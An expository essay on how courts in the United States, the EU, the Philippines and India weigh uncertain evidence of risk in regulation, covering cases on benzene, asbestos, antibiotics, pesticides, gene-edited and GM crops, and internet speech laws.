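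The Court rejected the limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, held that OSHA first had to show, by the ordinary civil standard of proof, that the existing exposure level posed a "significant risk". Like the studios in the Betamax case, the agency had to prove a chance of harm, so evidence that a chemical probably kills one worker in a thousand would be enough. Stevens added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

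Justice Stevens gave two examples to show when a risk is significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, but the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks four glasses a day for 70 years drinks about 102,000 glasses. If the risks add up, the lifetime risk is about one in 10,000, or a tenth of the risk from petrol vapour. If all 226 million Americans in 1980 drank that much, about 330 of them would die from it each year. OSHA has since treated one death per thousand workers, over a 45-year career, as a guide to what is significant.

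Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in dissent that the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. When OSHA did the calculation, it estimated that a career at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, far above Stevens's example. It restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. The demand for evidence improved the agency's case but did not change its conclusion. However, a report to OSHA in the original record had wrongly suggested that workers with high rates of leukaemia had breathed no more than 15 parts per million, an error that bore directly on the issue.

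In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court was much more trusting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of a reactor's waste would release no radiation. No permanent storage site existed, and the commission admitted that its assumption was uncertain. All eight participating justices accepted it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the commission had partly offset this optimism by assuming elsewhere that certain radioactive gases would all escape before the site was sealed. She also wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

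OSHA had to prove that benzene was dangerous before restricting it, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could assume that waste was safe and go on licensing reactors. The statutes explain most of the difference, because the commission only had to study and disclose environmental effects. Even so, the commission had less proof that waste was safe than OSHA had that benzene was dangerous. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so the commission's forecast remains untested. A New Mexico repository built in salt for military waste leaked a little radiation in 2014 when a drum burst. It had not yet been sealed, and the commission's assumption of zero release did not cover the period before sealing.

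### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA regulate chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". The agency began work on asbestos in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned the manufacture, import, processing and distribution of nearly every product containing asbestos, in three stages ending in 1996. The EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit cancelled most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

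Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. The statute required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and listed options from warning labels to a ban. The agency had compared a ban only with taking no further action. Judge Jerry Smith held that it had to start with the mildest option and work out the costs and benefits of each before choosing a ban. The EPA expected the ban on brakes and similar products to save about 102 lives, after discounting. Manufacturers said that stricter workplace controls could cut the exposure by up to 90%. If deaths fell in proportion, controls alone would save about 92 of those lives, and the ban would save only ten more. The EPA doubted that employers would obey such controls, but it had not done this calculation.

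The judges then examined the cost of saving a life. The agency had estimated cancers avoided and costs for only 31 of the 39 products it considered, according to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*. Its figures for five of them follow.

| Banned product | Cost | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
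| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | $207–263 million | 32 | $6–8 million |

For shingles, dividing the higher cost estimate of $34 million by the 0.32 lives saved gives $106 million a life. The 0.32 is an average, roughly equivalent to a one-in-three chance of saving one person. Smith thought that an agency willing to defend such spending had not taken costs seriously. But the rule as a whole would cost much less per life. The highest cost and the lowest number of lives saved give $800 million ÷ 148, or about $5.4 million a life, and the most favourable pairing gives about $2.2 million. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, and Smith said that he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the rule if the manufacturers had disputed only the EPA's figures.

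Smith cancelled the ban because the EPA had not studied what would replace asbestos. An engineering report that the agency had commissioned warned that substitutes might not be safe in older cars, whose brakes were designed for asbestos. Some substitutes could also cause cancer. "A death is a death", Smith wrote, whether it comes from asbestos or from its replacement. His reasoning was sound on brakes but weaker on pipes. He compared the few lives the pipe ban would save with as many as 20 deaths a year from factories making PVC, a plastic that would replace asbestos in pipes. But the EPA's estimate covered existing PVC plants, not the extra production the ban would cause, and the agency thought strict controls might reduce the toll to one death a year.

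Two technical choices also affected the result. The first was *discounting*, or counting a future cost or benefit for less than the same amount today. At 3% a year, a $103 bill due next year counts as $100 now. The EPA had discounted lives from the time a worker inhaled the asbestos. Smith said the EPA should discount from the time of injury, which often comes decades later. With a 30-year gap, each life would count as 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about 0.41. The three lives that the pipe ban would save would then count as about 1.24, and the cost per life would rise from $43–76 million to roughly $103–183 million.

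Many people object to discounting lives, since a worker's death in 2025 is as bad as one in 1995. Smith answered that a calculation which discounts money must also discount lives, so that it treats costs and benefits consistently. A good argument for this is that if money grows by 3% a year and lives keep their full value, a planner can always save more people by investing the budget for another year, and so never saves anyone. But discounting systematically favours preventing sudden deaths over preventing slow diseases, and the choice of rate greatly changes the weight given to harms a century away.

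The second choice was how many years of benefits to count. The EPA counted only the lives it expected to save by 2000 and described later ones as "unquantified benefits" that helped to justify the cost. Smith accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but he would not let an agency pick a short period and then rely on benefits outside it. A 20-year-old starting work would still face danger for more than 30 years after the EPA stopped counting. He was right that the agency could have used a longer period, but doing so would have added costs as well as lives saved, so it is unclear from the opinion whether the pipe ban would have looked better.

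The judges still allowed the EPA to ban products that were no longer made in the United States and future uses that nobody had yet invented, even though the agency could not estimate what those products and uses would be worth. The ruling makes it harder to remove a dangerous product from the market than to keep a new one out.

### What followed the asbestos ruling

Within a week, environmentalists were calling the statute inadequate, as sources cited by Nakayama (1992) show. Rothschild (2024) reports that the EPA never again tried to use the same power against a chemical already on the market, and that some agency staff blamed the duty to weigh costs against benefits. Ten years of work had failed against one of the best-understood carcinogens, so officials had little reason to expect success with a less understood chemical.

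American asbestos consumption had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a small fraction of that by the time of the 1991 ruling, as companies faced lawsuits and workplace limits, and it continued to fall to below 1,000 tonnes by the late 2010s. The ruling probably had a larger effect on the chemicals that the EPA never tried to ban, though nobody can count them. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when choosing what to do about it. The agency banned the last type of asbestos still imported in March 2024. Industry groups challenged that ban too, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit.

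### Facts, forecasts and the meaning of statutes

Two recent Supreme Court decisions separate questions that Wright had handled together. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The Court overturned *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. He left in place deferential review of agencies' factual findings and policy choices, and accepted that Congress may expressly leave some decisions to an agency.

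*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the environmental study for neglecting the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, three of them for narrower reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to look ahead. Quoting *Baltimore Gas*, he wrote that courts should be "most deferential" when an agency makes speculative assessments, predictions or scientific judgments, including judgments about what counts as significant.

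If the EPA wrote its lead rule today under the statute's original wording, judges would therefore decide for themselves whether "will endanger" covers a risk as well as a proven harm, but they would still defer to the agency's estimate of how much lead children absorb. Wright gave the EPA's reading "great deference", though he also thought the plain meaning of the words supported it. Congress settled the point in 1977 by letting the EPA act when, in its judgment, pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

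The same phrase governs pollution from new cars. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In 2025 it proposed to withdraw that finding, arguing that the statute did not cover global warming and that the science was less certain than it had believed. *Revisiting Precaution in Domestic Climate Change Litigation* (Angstadt, 2025) similarly describes opponents of climate regulation relying increasingly on scientific uncertainty. The EPA's final decision, in February 2026, rested on the legal argument. Judges owe that argument no deference, though they would have owed some to a new scientific judgment. *Loper Bright* thus limits agencies that want to withdraw protection as well as those that want to extend it.

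Deference to forecasts has limits too, and a reasonable forecast can fail in court because the agency did not explain it well enough. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, five justices suspended a plan to reduce smog because the agency had probably not adequately answered the objection that the plan's calculations might no longer hold if some states dropped out.

### Does rulemaking demand too much proof?

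Agencies know that judges will look for such gaps. Matthew Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), argues that they therefore predictably fail to regulate new technologies. Before it can issue a rule, an agency must publish a proposal, answer significant comments, estimate costs and benefits, and prepare to defend the rule in court. Companies can flood it with objections. When a technology is new, nobody has the information that these steps require, so the agency waits. While it waits, the industry grows, hires lobbyists and acquires customers who like the product. By the time the agency has its evidence, it may have lost the political chance to act.

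Wansley proposes that agencies should be able to suspend most uses of a risky new technology for a limited time while they run controlled experiments on it. Judges would have less power to review these temporary steps. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to lift the suspension or write an ordinary rule, supported by the usual proof. His examples are fracking (breaking underground rock to release oil and gas), self-driving cars and e-cigarettes.

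Defenders of the present system reply that the proof requirement catches mistakes. They can point to the brakes that might have caused more crashes, the misreported benzene levels, and the unseen harm of blocking a useful product. Scholars who favour what Wansley calls the "Common Law" model, which is similar to Dickinson's approach, would allow no rule until someone proves that its benefits exceed its costs. Wansley answers that delay changes what is politically possible, so even a rule with proven benefits may never be adopted.

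E-cigarettes offer evidence both for and against suspending a new product until it has been tested. The Food and Drug Administration did not extend its tobacco rules to them until 2016, and by 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students had used one in the past month. But trials have also shown that e-cigarettes help more smokers to quit than nicotine patches or gum do. A suspension in 2010 might have protected the teenagers but deprived smokers of this help, unless the experiments had been quick. The agency's tobacco statute makes the manufacturer show that a new product is appropriate for public health, which largely spares the agency from having to prove harm early. The agency later used this requirement to refuse applications for more than a million flavoured products, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that it had unfairly changed what it required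 of applicants.

Wansley accepts that a controlled trial would take too long for a disease that appears decades after exposure, as asbestos cancers do, and that it might be impossible or unethical for a catastrophic risk. Regulators facing those dangers still have to rely on animal studies, partial data and theory, the kind of evidence that Wright accepted in 1976.

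## The precautionary principle in courts outside the United States

American judges who review a regulator mostly ask what power Congress gave it. The EPA won the case over lead because the statute covered risks as well as proven harms. Courts in the European Union, the Philippines and India can also apply the precautionary principle directly. It appears in an EU treaty, in the Philippine Supreme Court's rules for environmental cases, and in the Indian Supreme Court's reading of the constitution.

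Lawyers use the name "precautionary principle" for at least three different rules. The mildest allows a government to act without proof of harm but does not require it to. Governments agreed to this version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires governments to act on good evidence of danger, and a court can overrule a government that fails to do so. The third version reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to use the technology must show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, combines the second and third versions.

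Suppose a new seed has a 5% chance of doing lasting damage. If the precautionary principle only permits regulators to take precautions, a judge would uphold either a ban or an approval. If it requires them to, the judge would have to insist on a ban if 5% is more than society accepts. If the company has the burden of proof instead, the result depends on the standard of proof. The company would win easily if it only had to show that its seed is more likely than not harmless, because that chance is 95%, but it would lose if it had to remove all reasonable doubt.

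### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors used the same drugs or related ones to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans, though nobody had proved the link. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of the antibiotic virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, sued to annul the ban.

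Pfizer had a strong point about the evidence. Denmark, which banned virginiamycin first, had conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, the family of drugs that includes virginiamycin. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then advised that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment had to wait for figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark submitted a further experiment on live rats, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

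The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld both bans in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces the steps that the judges required of the authorities:

1. Independent experts assess the possible harm, how serious it would be and how probable it is, as thoroughly as the data and the urgency allow.
2. The political authorities decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society.
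3. They consider whether the best available evidence indicates that the risk has passed that level, and if so they choose a proportionate response.

The authorities did not have to prove that the danger was real, but they could not act on "mere conjecture" either. The judges distinguished an uncertain risk from a purely hypothetical one, which has no scientific evidence behind it. Scientists around the world had observed resistance to antibiotics, and the Council could cite three studies linking the use of virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people. Nobody knew how often this happened or how many patients would suffer. Pfizer and Alpharma accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk", and the court agreed that zero could not be the threshold, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic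 additives* (2002).

The court's distinction between uncertain and hypothetical risks depends on the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the risk. A one-in-a-million risk supported by good studies may be uncertain, while a guess of one in ten is hypothetical. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar approach to the Large Hadron Collider in 2010, when a woman asked it to make the German government act against the experiments. The judges refused to hear her complaint because she had offered only a general distrust of physicists' theories. They added that she had to explain how the collider could cause the harm she feared, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

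The judges also held that politicians could depart from the scientific committee's advice if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana approves, arguing that scientists can estimate a risk but have no mandate to decide whether the public should bear it. But the court applied its own rules leniently. The Council had not obtained a proper opinion on the rat experiment, and the judges excused this as exceptional. They also let the Council ban bacitracin zinc without a committee opinion on that drug, because enough was known about related antibiotics.

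The case for the ban rested partly on a future benefit. Streptogramins were of little use to doctors in 1998, but the judges let the Council preserve them in case patients needed them later, since resistance was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". In 1999 the companies had asked the court to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to the EU Court of Justice's announcement, the court's president refused because the consequences of resistance would be very serious. An American judge applying the *Winter* test would have asked first whether the companies were likely to win.

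Later evidence mostly supports the Council. In Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium resistant to virginiamycin fell from about 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. This suggests that resistance was more reversible than the judges believed, at least on farms. Danish vets had to treat more young pigs for diarrhoea, but a panel that reviewed the change for the World Health Organization estimated that it raised the cost of producing a pig by only about 1%. It is harder to say whether any patient benefited, because streptogramins never became common medicines. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

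### Pesticides and bees

In the antibiotics cases, the principle allowed regulators to ban the drugs but did not require it, and the judges would probably have upheld a decision to leave them on sale. Five years later, in 2007, the same court treated the principle as a duty. After a challenge by Sweden, it annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the European Commission had not dealt with research linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease. Solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about safety was enough to require a refusal. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an inner limit on the discretion of EU institutions.

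EU pesticide law also reverses the burden of proof. A company must show that its product has no harmful effect on health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. Once a pesticide is approved, the Commission needs evidence to withdraw the approval early, but evidence that raises serious doubt is enough. In 2013, after beekeepers had lost many colonies, the Commission used this power to restrict three neonicotinoid insecticides. It stopped farmers from using them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, though not on sugar beet. Bayer and Syngenta sued over these restrictions, and BASF sued over a separate measure restricting a fourth insecticide, fipronil.

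The General Court of the European Union decided both disputes on the same day in May 2018. Bayer and Syngenta lost, while BASF won because the Commission had restricted fipronil without first assessing the impact (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). The Commission's own guidance of 2000 required officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the court held that officials need not carry out a formal economic analysis, but must find out the likely good and bad effects of both courses and take them into account.

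The European judges required only that somebody consider the costs, a much lighter duty than the one that defeated the American asbestos ban. BASF's victory changed little on farms because the EU's approval of fipronil had already expired.

Bayer appealed, and in May 2021 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021), ruled against it. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to reopen approvals on the slightest evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). The threshold is low, but in 2018 a larger review by the EU's food safety agency had found that most uses of the three insecticides endangered bees, and the EU had extended the ban to all outdoor crops.

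The restrictions also deprived farmers of treated seeds that had protected young rapeseed plants from flea beetles, and some turned to spraying older insecticides. The area of rapeseed grown in Britain fell by more than half between 2012 and 2021, although bad weather was partly responsible. The judges did not require the Commission to predict such effects precisely.

### Gene-edited crops

EU law requires a developer to assess the risks of a genetically modified organism (GMO) and obtain authorisation before releasing it. The 2001 directive that set out these rules exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders change a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes. At that time this mostly meant treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and selecting the useful plants. Newer tools such as CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen place.

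Garnett and Beck (2018) recount that in September 2016 the Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson shared a CRISPR-edited cabbage from his garden with a friend, believing that nobody had eaten one before. Meanwhile, the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups had challenged in court a French law that exempted mutagenesis in general from GMO regulation. The French judges referred the question to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Michal Bobek advised the court that organisms made by mutagenesis were in principle exempt, as Agence Europe's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are not, in principle, governed by GMO regulation* reported.

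In July 2018 the judges disagreed with him. They relied on the directive's preamble, which reserves the exemption for techniques with a long safety record, and gene editing did not have one. Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs* summarises their two reasons for caution. Editing a plant's own genes can produce the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and it can produce new varieties far faster and in far greater numbers than older mutagenesis. They thought exempting gene editing would defeat the purpose of the directive and fail to respect the precautionary principle.

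The judges had no evidence that a gene-edited plant had hurt anyone, and they did not weigh what such plants might do for farmers. They used the principle to interpret an unclear exemption narrowly, which put the burden of proof on developers. That burden is hard to meet because a technique needs years of safe use to be exempt from the rules, and the rules discourage people from using it.

Many plant scientists thought the result was backwards, and the Commission's chief scientific advisers agreed with much of their criticism that November. The full GMO procedure now applied to a plant with one small, deliberate change but not to a plant with thousands of random changes from radiation. If both methods produced the same mutation, no laboratory could tell the plants apart, so inspectors could not enforce the rule on imports. The judges were still partly right about speed, because even if each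 edited plant is no riskier than an irradiated one, more varieties mean more chances for something to go wrong. That would justify monitoring the new varieties more closely as a group, but it does little to justify treating each of them as a transgenic crop.

The ruling interpreted a statute, which legislators could change. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament approved the final text on June 17, 2026. In the Council of the European Union, six countries had voted against it and three, including Germany, had abstained. The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could have come from conventional breeding. These plants count as conventional once officials confirm that they qualify.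 Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides from this category. Plants with more extensive changes fall into Category 2 and stay under the GMO rules.

The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but according to the European Commission it applies only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants need the same authorisation as before. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simpler route to authorisation.

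Two lawsuits against the EU's NGT Regulation appeared on the EU courts' website in September 2026 (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Slovakia sued in the Court of Justice, and Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, an organic breeding association, sued in the General Court with several co-plaintiffs. Slovak prime minister Robert Fico said there was no evidence for the assurance that people had nothing to worry about (TASR, *PM Fico*). Scientists also disagree about the regulation. The Slovak Academy of Sciences supports it, while ENSSER accuses the academy of giving no scientific arguments (*Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*, 2026).

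According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the suit, Slovakia's case rests on the 2018 ruling that gene-edited organisms are GMOs. That argument is weak on its own, because the judges were interpreting a directive, and Parliament and the Council may write different rules. Slovakia would do better to argue that the precautionary principle binds the legislature itself. The Court of Justice accepted that it does in *Blaise* (2019), which began with the prosecution of French activists for damaging cans of weedkiller. But the judges looked only for an obvious error and upheld the pesticide law. If they review the new regulation as lightly, the EU's legislators will probably be free to relax a precaution on evidence as imperfect as the evidence that lets them impose one.

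### Eggplant and Golden Rice in the Philippines

Under the Philippine Supreme Court's 2010 rules for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle when it is not scientifically certain whether an activity harms the environment. Judges must then give the benefit of the doubt to the people's constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". European judges mostly check whether officials have used the principle reasonably, whereas Philippine judges must apply it to the dispute themselves.

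The first major test involved an eggplant with a bacterial gene that made it poisonous to the fruit and shoot borer, an insect that Filipino farmers were spraying heavily to control. Greenpeace and a farmers' network went to court to stop the field trials, and in December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled for them. It found no scientific consensus that the crop was safe, and found that the government had neglected its own biosafety rules. The judges wrote that the case for precaution is strongest when uncertainty coincides with possible harm that is serious and irreversible. They permanently banned the trials, struck down the 2002 regulation on modified crops, and froze new applications until the government replaced it.

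In July 2016 the Philippine Supreme Court unanimously reversed itself, holding that it should have dismissed the case because the trials had already ended in 2012. By the time of the reversal, the government had also issued new regulations. The court did not find that the eggplant was safe or that the judges had misapplied the precautionary principle. American courts had similarly avoided ruling on the physics in the collider case.

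Farmers in Bangladesh began growing a similar eggplant in 2014. In a randomised trial there, farmers who grew it harvested about 50% more and used over a third less pesticide. The judges could not have known this result in 2015, but it shows that their ban also carried a risk, because the alternative was an eggplant that farmers sprayed heavily with pesticide.

Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021 and the eggplant in 2022. Golden Rice carries added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and weakens their resistance to infection. A national survey in 2018–19 found it in roughly 15% of Filipino children under five. Opponents petitioned for a writ of *kalikasan* ("nature"), a special order against environmental damage that would affect several cities or provinces.

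In April 2024 the Court of Appeals granted the petition, revoked the permits for both crops and stopped commercial growing until the developers proved that the crops were safe and that they had complied with the law. The order almost completely reversed the burden of proof. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found Golden Rice safe to eat, but the judges were concerned about the remaining scientific disagreement and about weak monitoring once farmers were growing the crops. In August the judges refused to reconsider, and the crops' defenders took the case to the Supreme Court.

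In the European cases the principle protected health or the environment against a commercial interest, but the product delayed in the Philippines, Golden Rice, was itself a health measure. The Philippine constitution protects the right to health in the section just before the one on ecology, so the court could have cited children's health as a reason to resolve the doubt in favor of either side. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay in approving Golden Rice.

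That estimate assumes that the rice would have been ready and that families would have eaten it. An early version yielded poorly in field trials, so regulation did not cause all of the delay. Nobody had shown that Golden Rice reduces vitamin A deficiency in a whole community, and Philippine deficiency rates had already been falling with the help of vitamin capsules. The benefit and the harm were both forecasts, but the benefit was better supported, because doctors know what vitamin A does for a deficient child, while the petitioners could point mainly to gaps in the testing.

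### Modified mustard in India

India's Supreme Court adopted the precautionary principle in 1996, in a case about tanneries polluting rivers, and put the burden of proof on the industry to show that its activity was environmentally harmless. The court's judges later disagreed about what the principle requires of a regulator in a case over DMH-11, a mustard that scientists at Delhi University had modified to make hybrid seed easier to produce. The government approved the plant's release in October 2022. Supporters said that it yielded about 28% more than a standard variety and could reduce India's heavy imports of cooking oil. Critics replied that the standard variety was old. They also objected to a gene that lets the plant survive a weedkiller, a trait that most members of a court-appointed expert committee had advised against in 2013. Scientists had sown a few trial plots before the judges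 asked the government to wait.

In July 2024 two justices of India's Supreme Court disagreed over the approval of genetically modified mustard. Justice B. V. Nagarathna cancelled the approval, holding that the regulators had broken the precautionary principle by relying on foreign research instead of Indian studies of the plant's effects on health and the environment. Justice Sanjay Karol found that the regulators had considered the matter properly and would have let field trials proceed under strict safeguards. The permit required the developers to study the effect on honeybees after release. Karol accepted that precaution could include learning from a controlled release, while Nagarathna required the studies beforehand.

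Both judges told the government to draw up a national policy on genetically modified crops, and the dispute over the mustard went to a larger bench. The trial plots could not expand while the judges disagreed, so the split delayed the crop just as a ruling against it would have.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, made the best-known objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the mild version, that governments need not wait for certainty before regulating, but rejects the strong version, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm unless somebody proves it safe. Regulation can also cause serious harm, for example by keeping a medicine from patients or pushing farmers towards a worse chemical, so the strong version, applied consistently, forbids both regulating and not regulating.

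In the hypothetical water case, the treatment will kill 100 people, but refusing it leaves a 10% chance that 10,000 will die of an infection it would have stopped. The strong principle therefore rules out both options. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they consider the risks of only one option. They worry more about vivid dangers and new losses than about benefits they never receive, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

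Noah Sachs, another law professor, replied in 2011 that no legal system applies the principle to everything. A statute puts the burden on a company that wants to sell a pesticide, not on the officials who might refuse it, so a judge can always reach a decision. This answers the charge of paralysis, but the harm that worried Sunstein remains. The Philippine judges easily reached a decision on Golden Rice, but children could still go without the vitamin.

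Other defenders would keep the principle for the worst cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as *maximin*, only when

- they have no reliable probabilities,
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures,
- the other options could end in something unacceptable, and
- the outcomes they fear are realistic.

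The water case fails the first condition because the chance of success is known, so a planner can compare averages. If nobody knew the chance, the cautious choice might be to use the treatment, though some people associate precaution with refusing new technology. The worst outcome with the treatment is that it fails, leaving 100 deaths from the reaction and 10,000 from the infection. The worst outcome without it is 10,000 deaths from an infection it could have stopped. If the people choosing count the infection deaths in both outcomes, maximin favours refusal, because a treatment that fails adds 100 deaths. If they count only the deaths their own choice causes, maximin favours the treatment.

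Sunstein has moved partway towards this position. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he accepted that it can be worth paying to keep an option open when a loss would be permanent, much as Brooks argues for preliminary injunctions. He also accepted some special caution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the costs of the caution and any catastrophe it might itself cause. The confined principle is much easier to defend, but it requires the feared outcome to be realistic, so regulators must still distinguish uncertain from hypothetical risks, as the judges did in *Pfizer*. It also gives no clear answer when either regulating or not regulating could lead to disaster.

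Of the disputes above, antibiotic resistance fits the confined principle best, because the harm could have been grave and hard to undo, and farmers had other ways to raise pigs. Golden Rice fits poorly. Its new genes might spread into other rice and prove hard to remove, as engineered alfalfa genes did in the American West, but nobody had given a realistic account of how this would become a catastrophe. Going without the rice could also cause irreversible harm, since children who go blind from vitamin A deficiency do not recover their sight.

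## Free speech rulings on internet regulation and predicted harm

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges treat restrictions on speech as a danger in themselves. The government therefore has to prove that the speech does harm and that the law will reduce it. If the evidence is unclear, courts usually strike down the law, whereas scientific doubt about a pesticide's safety helps European regulators restrict it.

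How much the government must prove depends on the level of scrutiny. Under *strict scrutiny*, a law must be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, it must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to *content-based* laws, which single out speech for its subject or message, and intermediate scrutiny to *content-neutral* ones. Laws that don't affect speech need only a conceivable rational basis.

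Suppose a few small studies suggest that late-night messaging reduces teenagers' sleep. A state that closes every messaging service to minors after midnight has a fair chance of persuading a judge that the studies are enough. If it instead closes only the services where teenagers discuss politics, it will almost certainly lose on the same evidence.

### The internet of 1996

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

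Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also written the Betamax opinion, relied on the trial judges' 410 findings of fact about the internet in 1996, most of which the two sides had agreed on. About 40 million people were online. Nearly all sexually explicit pictures came with a warning, so a user was unlikely to reach one by accident. Nobody could reliably check a person's age in a chat room or by email, and most noncommercial websites could not afford to check credit cards. In practice, the law would therefore silence adults who were entitled to speak to one another. A parent might even have gone to prison for emailing birth control advice to a 17-year-old at college.

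Stevens accepted one forecast about software and rejected another. The trial judges had found that parents would soon have a reasonably effective way to block explicit material at home, and Stevens counted this finding against the law. The government suggested that senders could label their messages so that software could screen them out, but that software did not exist, and Stevens would not rely on "unproven future technology". The first forecast had better support because filtering products were already on sale. The burden of proof also mattered, since the government had to show that less restrictive measures would not work as well, and the Senate had voted for the provisions without a hearing.

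In the opinion's most quoted sentence, Stevens wrote that the interest in free expression "outweighs any theoretical but unproven benefit of censorship". He was answering the government's claim that indecent material drove people away from the internet and that the law would help it grow. He found this implausible because the internet was already growing extremely fast. He still accepted the harm to children as a reason to regulate.

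The internet kept growing without the law. Filters became widely available, but in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey only 39% of parents of teenagers said they used parental controls to block, filter or monitor what their children did online. The finding that users seldom came across sexual material by accident soon looked wrong. In a national survey from 1999 and 2000, about a quarter of internet users aged 10 to 17 had come across unwanted sexual pictures in the past year, and by 2005 about a third had. The law might not have prevented much of this, because a lot of the material came from abroad.

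### Section 230 and the man with the T-shirts

Some House members had opposed the criminal provisions and offered an amendment to replace them, but Congress passed both. The amendment became Section 230, under which nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Congress was also responding to a 1995 New York ruling that had exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate.

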